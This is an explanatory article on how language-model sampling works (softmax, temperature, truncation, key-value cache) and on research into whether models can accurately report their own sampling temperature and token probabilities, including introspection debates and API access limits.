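# Whether language models can report their own output probabilities and sampling state

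## How a language model's next word is drawn, and what is kept afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each entry in a fixed vocabulary coming next. A separate, much simpler program called the sampler then picks one entry at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the two steps repeat until the reply is finished. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including what it writes about itself.

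People ask chatbots how sure they are of an answer, whether they nearly gave a different one, and what settings they are running under. A *self-report* is a statement a model makes, in words or numbers, about its own state, settings or probabilities. Unless it is true by luck, a self-report can be true only if the relevant information reaches the network while it is writing the statement, and the loop that generates the text determines which information does.

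### From text to a drawn token

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions. After the final layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter.

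A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which always gives a positive number, and divides each of these numbers by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. These probabilities are the *next-token distribution*.

Most samplers do not use this distribution as it stands. They first divide every logit by a number T, the *temperature*. With z_i for the logit of token i, the formula that Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature*, gives for the resulting probability is:

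`p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)`

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Other temperatures give other splits:

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
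| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the next-token distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more probable, and higher ones make the distribution more even, but the order of the tokens stays the same at every setting. A is 2.7 times as probable as B at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2. A's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and all three tokens approach a probability of one third as T grows without limit.

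Many samplers also apply *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the example at T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 removes C because A and B together reach 0.910, and rescaling raises A to 0.731 and B to 0.269. If the sampler applies temperature first, the same rule at T = 2 removes nothing, because A and B reach only 0.814. The effect of top-p therefore depends on the temperature, and a C in the output rules out some combinations of the two settings. The sampler draws the token from the distribution that remains after temperature and truncation, called the *sampling distribution*.

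To draw a token, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose the number is 0.7 and there is no truncation. At T = 1, A covers the line up to 0.665 and B covers it from there to 0.910, so the sampler picks B. At T = 0.5, A extends to 0.867, so the sampler picks A. At T = 2 it picks B again, the same token as at T = 1, so a single drawn token is very little evidence of the temperature used.

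### Log-probability, surprisal and entropy

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), a position paper on what these probabilities can represent, gives this product as the usual definition of a language model. The product shrinks fast as a string gets longer, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. At T = 1, the log-probabilities are −0.408 for A, −1.408 for B and −2.408 for C, which are the original logits minus a constant. If the network produced the same logits at two consecutive steps, the string "A B" would have a log-probability of −1.816, or a probability of about 0.163.

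The *surprisal* of a token that appeared is its log-probability with the sign reversed. C, the least likely of the three tokens, would have a surprisal of 2.408 if it appeared. *Entropy* is the average surprisal over the whole distribution, with each token weighted by its probability, and it measures how open the choice was before a token was drawn. It is near zero when one token is almost certain. In the example it is 0.83 at T = 1, falls to 0.44 at T = 0.5, and rises to 1.02 at T = 2, close to the maximum of 1.10 that three equally likely tokens would give. Because surprisal describes a single token and entropy describes the whole distribution, a model could report one well and the other badly.

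How developers trained the network also affects what its probabilities mean. In pretraining they fit it to a very large body of text, so its distribution estimates how such text continues. In *post-training* they turn this text predictor into an assistant, in part by rewarding whole replies. As Wagner and Abend point out, a model would earn the most reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring reply, and developers limit this tendency by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution. Post-trained models can end up with narrow distributions, on which temperature has little effect. For example, with logits of 10, 0 and 0, the first token has a probability above 0.999 at T = 1 and still 0.987 at T = 2.

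### What later positions receive

After the draw, only the token's identity goes back into the network as input, not the probabilities, the temperature, the truncation rule or the random number.

The software that runs the model does keep some intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. In each attention layer, every position produces a key vector and a value vector. A later position compares its query vector with the earlier keys and takes in a mix of the earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Since the earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, the software stores them in the *key-value cache* for all later positions to read.

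Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, before the layer updates that vector. In a 40-layer network, layer 40 computes a key and a value from the output of layer 39, then produces the final vector, from which the network computes the logits. The cache stores that key and value but not the final vector, so later positions cannot read it. The closest information to the logits that they can read comes from the output of layer 39.

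A second restriction is that a position can read the cached contents of layer 40 only in its own layer 40, when nearly all of its computation is over. By contrast, it can still process what it reads in layer 20 through twenty more layers. So the cache may hold a good deal of information about a past distribution, but the model reads the part closest to the finished probabilities too late to do much with it. The architecture doesn't determine whether a model reads this information back or recomputes the probabilities when someone asks, so only experiments can settle the question.

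The cache adds no information to the text. Given the weights (the numbers that training has fixed), the tokens determine every key and value, apart from rounding error. Software could discard the cache, run the network on the whole text again, and get the same contents back. Suppose one model runs twice on the same prompt, once at temperature 0.5 and once at 2, and both runs happen to produce the same twenty tokens. The network is then in the same state in both runs, so the same question about the temperature will produce the same logits. Only the samplers differ, and they will draw the reply at 0.5 in one run and at 2 in the other.

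By the same reasoning, the network holds no separate record of whether the sampler or a person chose a token. Some interfaces let a developer write the opening words of a model's reply, a practice known as *prefill*. The cache is then the same as if the sampler had drawn those words. An improbable prefill may still stand out because it is improbable, but so would an equally improbable draw by the sampler.

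Anyone who has the weights and the exact preceding text can run the network again and recover the next-token distribution, but not the temperature, because neither the weights nor the text determines it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that the temperature can affect a model's report of it only through the growing text, most of which the model itself has written. The operator sets the temperature when running the model, and the model has no direct access to it. An operator could write the temperature into the prompt, but then the model would only be copying it.

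### How much text reveals about temperature

Text can carry a lot of evidence about the temperature, at least for someone who also has the logits. Mikhaylovskiy estimates the temperature T by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed tokens most probable. At that value, the sum of the observed tokens' logits equals the sum expected on average at that temperature.

The temperature in the three-token example can be estimated by hand. Suppose the sampler draws ten times from logits 2, 1 and 0 and produces six As, three Bs and one C. The average logit of the drawn tokens is 1.5. The expected logit is 1.58 at T = 1 and 1.32 at T = 2, and it equals 1.5 at a temperature of about 1.2, which is the estimate. If all ten draws are A instead, the average is 2. The expected logit is below 2 at every positive temperature, so the estimate falls to zero. But ten As in a row are the most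 likely result at both T = 0.3 and T = 0.1, so the text isn't enough to distinguish those two temperatures.

The same thing happens with real models. Mikhaylovskiy had open models of up to 14 billion parameters write ten 200-token texts at each of 25 temperatures between 0.001 and 2.401, with no truncation. Temperatures estimated from a model's own logits were close to the true setting for most models, but were systematically off at both ends of the range. At the low end, the cause is again that different settings produce the same text. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the gap at the high end.

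Estimates made with another model's logits varied widely in accuracy. Within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, they were nearly as good as a model's estimates of its own text. Other pairs showed little or no correlation between the estimate and the actual setting, and models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model tended to give estimates that were too high. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to their narrower distributions. If a model gives high probability to very few continuations, ordinary text looks as if it was sampled at a high temperature. The method also gives temperatures for text written by people, from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for news articles and jokes, although no sampler produced that text. The estimate therefore measures how improbable a text is under a particular model, and it matches a sampler setting when that model, or a closely related one, generated the text.

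This was a favourable case for the estimator, which had the full set of logits at every position and a numerical solver to process them. A model answering a question in conversation has no table of logits to consult, so anything it says about its temperature has to rest on a rougher judgement of the same kind. That judgement is unlikely to do well where the exact method fails.

### Calibration

The operator can look up the true value of the temperature. Confidence is harder to check because a single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers look at many answers together. A model is *calibrated*, in Wagner and Abend's sense, if the answers it gives with confidence p are right about a fraction p of the time. The confidence may be a probability computed from the logits or a number the model states in words.

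Researchers often use two measures. To compute expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

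A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### What providers still expose

A researcher needs access to the true numbers to check a self-report, and the companies with the strongest models have been withdrawing that access. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). More generally, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove these parameters whenever the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none"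 setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so temperature and log-probabilities remain usable on those three with reasoning switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, but the changelog entry does not mention sampling. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns only that parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

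Anthropic's policy for its newest models is similar. Developers have to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Fable 5.2, and a request with a prefilled reply returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The guide's list of baseline settings has no entry for log-probabilities. For the preceding model on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k must be unset. Anthropic had already rejected non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The sampling parameters and prefill can now each cause an error on the fast, high-volume model Claude Haiku 5.5 as well, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other temperatures, because a note of 3 November on text watermarks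 makes an exception for requests that set one.

People outside the companies can no longer run some of the self-report experiments on these models in their original form. They cannot vary the temperature of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 and ask the model to report it, and they cannot use prefill to insert words into Fable 5.2's response.

Probabilities are slightly easier to recover. Wagner and Abend note that repeated sampling can often approximate the probabilities that a closed model does not show. The approximation is coarse, though. A hundred samples would give an estimate within about 0.04 of token B's true probability of 0.245, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand would most likely not appear.

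A model that reasons before it answers writes different reasoning each time, so the frequencies average over many next-token distributions, one for each version of the reasoning. Recomputing any one of these distributions requires the exact reasoning text, which may not be available. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic returns no reasoning text by default and only a summary if the developer asks for one.

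Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have none of these limits. Whoever runs one can see every logit and control the sampler, which let Mikhaylovskiy test so many temperatures. But the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the most detailed evidence does not come from the most capable systems.

### Four things to ask a model about

Experiments on self-knowledge have asked models several quite different kinds of questions. A question about temperature, for example, is about the sampler. The operator's settings contain the correct value, and the model can only try to infer it from the text.

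Asking how probable a certain word was means asking about one token. The correct answer is the token's log-probability, which the network computed at the time and would compute again if rerun on the same text.

When a model reports on a whole answer, such as how likely it is to be right, there is no single number to check the report against. One could compare the model's stated confidence with how often such answers are right, or with the probability the model assigns to the answer. A self-report can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The second also takes some work to calculate, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In Wagner and Abend's example of a coin toss, a model may put some of its probability on "heads" and some on "the coin landed on heads".

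Finally, an experimenter can ask about the *answer distribution*, which is how often the model would give each distinct answer if asked the same question many times. Its entropy can be high even when nearly every token in the visible reply was close to certain. For example, a single uncertain choice between two words early on can commit the model to one of two quite different answers. To report the answer distribution correctly, the model would have to describe replies that the sampler never drew.

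## Models asked for their own sampling temperature

Temperature is a convenient first test of self-report because the operator sets it and so knows the right answer. Comșa and Shanahan point out that it also has no counterpart in human life, so a model can't rely on imitating how people describe themselves. Their test, reported in June 2025, led to a dispute over whether a correct answer counts as introspection if the model inferred it from its own text.

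### The elephant sentences

Comșa and Shanahan used Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output changed more with temperature than the newer Gemini Pro 1.5's did. They used 0.5 as the low temperature and 1.5 as the high one, on a scale from 0 to 2.

When asked to estimate its sampling temperature, the model usually replied that it had none, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. It was then told that it was a language model with a temperature parameter, and asked whether the setting was high or low. At the low setting, it listed some signs to look for and concluded, correctly, that its temperature was relatively low. At the high setting, it rambled about the concept and never answered.

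A third prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect in a short paragraph on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and end with the word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

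This didn't always work. An appendix gives ten more replies at the high setting, and two of them end in LOW. Comșa and Shanahan included these replies to show how much they vary, so eight out of ten is not an accuracy rate. In several of them, the reasoning doesn't support the verdict. In one, the model uses garbled language to describe its sentence as specific, understandable and objective, which ought to suggest a low temperature, but then answers HIGH. In another, the model writes an ordinary sentence about mother elephants protecting the herd's babies, followed by a paragraph that soon becomes incoherent. If anything in that reply indicated the temperature, it was the paragraph, but the model was supposed to be judging the sentence.

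### A lightweight definition of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this conception "lightweight" because it doesn't require the model to have direct or special access to itself. It resembles theories that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior.

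The definition excludes some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't have done. They attribute the whole description to mimicry of human writers, since it probably had little to do with the model's actual computation. With temperature, they can identify each causal step. The setting affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about that style, and the reasoning leads to its answer. This requires a broad sense of "internal", because the sampler sits outside the network, and they use the word for any process that the user can't see.

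However, a causal link can easily arise without the network judging its temperature, because the sampler also draws the final HIGH or LOW at that temperature. Suppose a network ignores its sentence and always gives LOW a probability of 0.8 and HIGH a probability of 0.2. The sampler will draw HIGH 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 28% of the time at 1.5. Over equal numbers of runs at each temperature, the verdict will be right 61% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, it will be right only 39% of the time.

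In this example the temperature does cause the difference between the verdicts. Comșa and Shanahan ask for a "relevant" causal connection, and would presumably say that this one isn't relevant. But an experimenter can't distinguish relevant from irrelevant connections if the verdict's sampling temperature changes along with the sentence's. The experimenter needs to sample every verdict at the same temperature, whatever the setting for the sentence was.

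### Privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues replied in August 2025 with an analogy, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them up, shows them the thermometer, and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads the thermometer and answers correctly. The fever caused this accurate answer, so it meets the lightweight definition. But few people would call it introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

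Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, which requires *privileged access*. A process counts as introspection if it yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is open to a third party without special knowledge. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Because the definition compares amounts of computation, a third party isn't at a disadvantage merely for having slower hardware. Song and colleagues also allow for a version that leaves out very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron.

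Song and colleagues have a practical reason for wanting a model's self-report to go beyond what any reader of its output could say. If it doesn't, asking the model is no better than asking an outside evaluator. Comșa and Shanahan had suggested that the sample text and the reasoning could sit in a hidden monologue. Song and colleagues think this changes little, since a third party could also prompt the model for text and judge it.

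A third party who runs the same model on the same transcript repeats its computation exactly, using the same amount of compute. An ordinary language model's report could never be more reliable than that. The definition therefore allows introspection only if the third party has to use something else, such as a different model or a compute-intensive probe of the network's internals. Song and colleagues seem to intend this, because they would accept a report of temperature based on internal configurations that a third party could reach only with such a probe.

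Comșa and Shanahan recognized part of the problem. They note that any model could take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had written it, so they asked for the sentence and the judgment about temperature in a single reply. This makes it more natural to speak of one author, but it doesn't change the computation.

Later papers mostly agree with Song and colleagues about what "introspection" should mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) would reserve the term for access to internal states, because otherwise a model could introspect by reading its own transcript. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) focus on a strong sense of introspection that requires both privileged access and the formation of representations about the model's own representations. They also recognise an account of introspection that is easier to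 satisfy, in which people know themselves by inference.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define "strict" privileged access to a quantity as access a model has because its internal states encode the quantity, when an observer with only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. They list the sampling process as an example of such an internal state. This seems wrong for a temperature set by an operator, because the network never receives the setting. A text may well be too short for an observer to infer the temperature, but then the model can't infer it either.

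### Factual, neutral and crazy sentences

Song and colleagues suspected that the Gemini model had been judging how creative its sentence was, so they varied creativity separately from temperature. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The rest of the prompt followed Comșa and Shanahan's. The Gemini models from the original test were no longer available, so Song and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They ran each prompt three times at each temperature, which gave 567 replies per model.

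All four models nearly always answered HIGH when asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when asked for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

Song and colleagues then tested for privileged access, using only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. They compared a model's judgment of the temperature, given in the same reply as its sentence, with judgments made in fresh conversations by the same model or one of the other three. In the fresh conversations, the judging model saw the sentence and the style and subject that the prompt had requested. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

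The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The judges in the fresh conversations ran at temperature 0, while a model judging itself wrote its verdict at the temperature under test, which could be as high as 2 and made the verdict noisier. But it also had its own reflection paragraph as evidence, and in Comșa and Shanahan's examples this paragraph was often the strangest part of the reply. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

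Other researchers have since used outside observers in this way. One baseline in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) is an observer that sees only the visible text. Eight open-weight models had to say whether an experimenter had altered their computation, and none did better than chance, although their internal states contained the information needed to answer. Temperature is even harder for a model to report, because the setting isn't in the network at all.

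### Whether misleading prompts made the test too hard

The design pushes accuracy towards chance. Two thirds of the prompts ask for a factual or a crazy sentence. A model that always judges these by style will get half of them right, because low and high temperatures are equally common. Its overall accuracy would then be only 67% even if it judged every neutral sentence correctly, and 58% if it judged 75% of them correctly. The pooled result is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can judge ordinary text.

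Still, every judge could see which style was requested in the prompt. A careful judge would have allowed for this by considering whether the sentence was odd even for a crazy sentence, or loose for a factual one. The models evidently made little or no such correction, so the experiment does show a failure of reasoning.

The design is a fair test of privileged access. A model that could read its temperature directly would not need to consider style, so it would outperform an outsider when prompts were misleading. None of the models did, as the architecture would suggest.

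The results also weaken the original examples. If a model would answer HIGH for a whimsical sentence at any temperature, its answer is right only when the temperature happens to be high. Song and colleagues grant that the reports may depend somewhat on the temperature, and so may meet the lightweight definition, but they object that this dependence is too fragile for the reports to be reliable.

A better test of inference would use neutral prompts and longer texts, and sample every verdict at temperature 0. It would also need models that apply the temperature setting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which requests temperature 0 throughout, flags models that reject the parameter and three that are known to ignore it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, also ignores the parameter for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its documentation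 (2026). An experimenter who missed this would grade the model's answers against a temperature that the sampler never used.

### How much a text can reveal

Even an ideal judge can only use the evidence in the text, and it is possible to calculate how much there is. The calculation is simplest for 1/T. The log-probability of token i is z_i/T minus the logarithm of the total of all the exponentials. As 1/T increases, this log-probability changes at a rate of z_i minus the average logit under the sampling distribution. A token with an above-average logit is therefore evidence for a lower temperature, and a token with a below-average logit is evidence for a higher one. The mean square of this rate is called the Fisher information, and here it is simply the variance of the logits:

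`information per token = sum_i p_i (z_i − average logit)^2`

In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the variance at T = 1 is 0.424. Information adds up over tokens, and the standard error of a good estimate of 1/T is about one over the square root of the total information. This is about 0.49 after 10 tokens and 0.15 after 100.

Tokens sampled from a narrow distribution give far less information about the temperature. If there are two possible tokens and one has a probability of 0.999, the information per token is about 0.05. A hundred such tokens give a standard error of 0.46, about the same as 11 tokens from the three-token example would give.

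Suppose a judge only has to tell a temperature of 0.5 from 1.5. With ten tokens drawn from the three-token logits, the best possible rule is right 89% of the time. With ten tokens from the narrow distribution, it is right 55% of the time, because even at 1.5 the unlikely token appears in fewer than one run in ten. A hundred tokens from the narrow distribution raise this to 82%. Real sentences mix open choices with nearly forced ones, and post-trained models tend to have narrow distributions, so a single short sentence, particularly a factual one, may not contain enough evidence for any judge.

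Estimates from longer texts are much more accurate. Mikhaylovskiy's maximum-likelihood estimator was accurate over most of the temperature range with 200 tokens. Its estimates for human-written texts had a standard deviation within each collection that ranged from 0.04 for film reviews to 0.15 for Python code. That spread includes real differences between the texts, so the error of a single estimate is probably smaller.

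Accuracy also depended on which model did the estimating. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones, and models without post-training did slightly better than those with it. Gemma and Phi models estimated temperature poorly, and the temperature of their own text was hard to estimate. A model's weights are therefore useful evidence about the temperature of its text. Because a model judging its own text can use those weights, it might have had an advantage over another model, even without direct access to the temperature setting. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage on their short sentences, so the models either weren't using this evidence or didn't have enough text for it to help.

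An older informal test suggests that models can estimate temperature from longer texts with some accuracy. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 200 stories at random temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, then guessed the temperature of each one. The correlation between its guesses and the actual temperatures was 0.62. Its guesses put pairs of stories in the right order 73% of the time, and 83% when the temperatures differed by more than 0.3. The test excluded temperatures below 0.5 because the stories were nearly all alike, and those above 1.5 because the stories were often incoherent.

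These results are compatible with the chance-level accuracy that Song and colleagues found. A story contains much more evidence than a sentence, and these prompts didn't push the style in either direction. Ranking is also easier than answering HIGH or LOW, since a model that always guesses too high can still put two stories in the right order. The test included no other model or human judge for comparison, so it provides no evidence about privileged access.

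An outsider who can query a model many times can estimate its temperature better than one who reads a single text. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes a method that sends the same prompt many times and counts how often each next token appears. Temperature divides the gap between any two tokens' logits, so an outsider can estimate it by dividing the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities before temperature by the difference between the logarithms of their observed frequencies. In the three-token example, A is 2.7 times as probable as B before temperature. If A turns up 1.6 times as often as B, the temperature is about 2. This method requires the original probabilities and many samples, so it takes far more computation than one verdict and wouldn't by itself rule out privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition.

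### Models that choose their own temperature

The obvious reason a model couldn't report its sampling temperature is that the operator sets it. That reason doesn't apply to some newer systems, which compute the temperature themselves.

The simplest approach is to let the model set its temperature through a tool call. In *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, Parhar (2025) built a system that lets Qwen2.5-7B request a new temperature mid-reply, for example a low one for arithmetic and a higher one for a poem. The request is part of the text, so the model can report it later by copying it, as can anyone else who reads the full transcript.

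*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoDeco, which adds two small heads to the network to predict its sampling settings. Both heads read the final vector at each position. One outputs a temperature for the next token, and the other uses this temperature and the same vector to output a top-p value. Wang and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the heads, for 400 steps. Sampling with the predicted settings did about as well as sampling with fixed settings that they had tuned on the test questions themselves.

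AutoDeco also adjusts its predicted temperature in response to written requests. Wang and colleagues noticed that asking for more varied or more certain answers sometimes moved the temperature in the right direction, and they trained the system to do this consistently. On 100 questions, the average temperature was 0.72 with no request, 0.61 after a request for low diversity, and 0.82 after a request for high diversity. The control is still imprecise, since a request for no randomness lowered the temperature only modestly, when it should have fallen to nearly zero.

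A model with AutoDeco can follow a request for a temperature because the network processes the request as part of the text, and the head uses the result to set the temperature. To report that temperature, the model would need information from the head's output to reach later text, and AutoDeco provides no path for this. The chosen temperature goes only to the sampler, and the key-value cache doesn't hold the final vector that the head used.

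Still, AutoDeco's heads are part of the weights and their output depends only on the final vector, so the text and weights determine the temperature, which they don't when an operator sets it. Anyone who reruns the system on the same text can recover every token's temperature exactly. The model could in principle recompute it too, as it could an old token's probability, but nobody has trained the frozen network to do this. A report would also need to specify which tokens it was about, because the temperature changes from one to the next.

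Some systems don't allow even this kind of recovery. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Introspective LLM" in which a small policy network also reads the final vector but chooses the temperature partly at random. It randomly decides whether to change the current value and, if so, draws a new one. Two runs could therefore produce the same text at different temperatures. Zhou and colleagues trained this policy together with the language model on mathematics problems, and found that it gives higher temperatures to uncertain reasoning steps and lower ones to calculations and final answers. "Introspective" here refers to control based on internal states, and they did not ask the model to report anything.

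Scenario-Actor, from Kong and Lin's *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026), may be the best candidate for an accurate report. It chooses one temperature for the whole reply, based on the state of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 of 32 as the model processes the prompt. Later positions can access the middle layers early enough to use them. The system places the prompt on five scales, such as rigorous versus brainstorming, and averages temperatures that Kong and Lin assigned to the ends of the scales, from 0.30 for rigorous prompts to 1.50 for playful ones.

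In this system, a request for a crazy sentence would probably get a high temperature and a request for a factual one a low temperature. The models that Song and colleagues tested would then often report the temperature correctly without changing how they judge it. But an outsider who read the prompt could make the same guess, so this accuracy would not show privileged access.

Training a model to report its chosen temperature could run into the same problem. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal signals such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports matched the signals well on new text. But when they replaced a signal with a different value, the reports often didn't change to match. For signals in late layers, at positions before the end of the text, the reports were no better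 than chance. The models had learned to predict the signal from other information that correlated with it. Training them on replaced values as well fixed much of this, especially in the middle layers.

AutoDeco produces its temperature after the last layer, later than any of these signals. If an experimenter overrode the head's output, the change would affect later positions only through the sampled tokens, so even a model trained on replaced values would have to guess the temperature from the text. A designer could solve this by feeding the chosen temperature back into the network as an extra input at the next position. The model could then report the setting itself, using information that an outsider with only the text would lack. Zhou and colleagues' system does part of this, since it uses the previous temperature to choose the next one, but it doesn't feed that temperature to the network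 that writes the text.

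## Models asked which word or sentence they find more probable

The operator sets the temperature, but the network computes the probability of each word. Anyone running an open-weight model can read that probability and compare it with the model's own report. In most such experiments, researchers ask the model which of two words or sentences is better or more likely, rather than asking it for a numerical probability. Linguists first asked such questions to test models' grammar, and researchers later used them to test self-knowledge.

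### One pair of sentences, two measurements

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, use this pair to illustrate their method. For the direct measurement, the experimenter runs the model on each sentence, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and subtracts one total from the other:

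`ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)`

Suppose the log-probabilities total −24 for the sentence with "are" and −27 for the one with "is". ΔDirect is then 3, so the model assigns the first sentence about 20 times the probability of the second. The opening words are the same in both sentences, so their log-probabilities cancel, and the difference comes from the verb and the words after it.

For the prompted measurement, the experimenter puts both sentences into a question, asks which is the better English sentence, and ends the prompt with "My answer is". The experimenter then compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. No sampler is involved, so the verdict can't depend on the temperature, as it could in the elephant experiment. Models often favour one position, so the experimenter asks again with the sentences swapped and averages the two results:

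`ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1"|p1) − log P("2"|p1)) + (log P("2"|p2) − log P("1"|p2))]`

p1 is the prompt with S1 first, and p2 is the prompt with S1 second. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1 in the first order, then 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. The two bracketed terms are 2.20 and −0.41, so ΔMeta is 0.90. The model favours "are" overall, although it would have given the wrong answer in the second order. For both measurements, the sign shows which sentence the model favours and the size shows how strongly.

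The model computes a probability for each verb as it processes the question, but in a different context. After the first sentence, it will probably assign a high probability to a repetition of that sentence, and so a low one to whichever verb comes second. To report which verb it ordinarily gives the higher probability, the model has to correct for this or judge the sentences in some other way.

### Hu and Levy's four methods

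*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct measurement with three kinds of prompt. One test item is the unfinished sentence "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", which should end in "wings". The direct measurement is the probability the model gives to "wings" after these words. A simple question asks what word is most likely to come next and then gives the sentence, so the answer comes right after "large". An instruction does the same but begins by telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant. A complex question gives the sentence first and then asks for the best next word, so the question comes between the sentence and the answer. A model that did the task perfectly would give "wings" the same probability under all four methods.

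Hu and Levy used these methods on four tasks, which they ordered by distance from ordinary word prediction:

1. predicting the last word of a sentence
2. choosing between two last words, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the"
3. judging whether a single sentence is good English
4. choosing the better of two sentences

They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

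The direct method nearly always performed best. Its results generally correlated less with the prompted results as the prompts went from the simple question to the instruction to the complex question, and as the tasks went from predicting a word to comparing sentences. Accuracy didn't follow the same order. Models that could do the grammar tasks at all did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time.

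Hu and Levy concluded that a model may know a rule of grammar even if it fails a prompted test of it. They suggested a parallel with linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On this view, a model's string probabilities reflect its competence, and its answers to prompts are performance. They also warned that researchers were losing access to string probabilities, the better measurement. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

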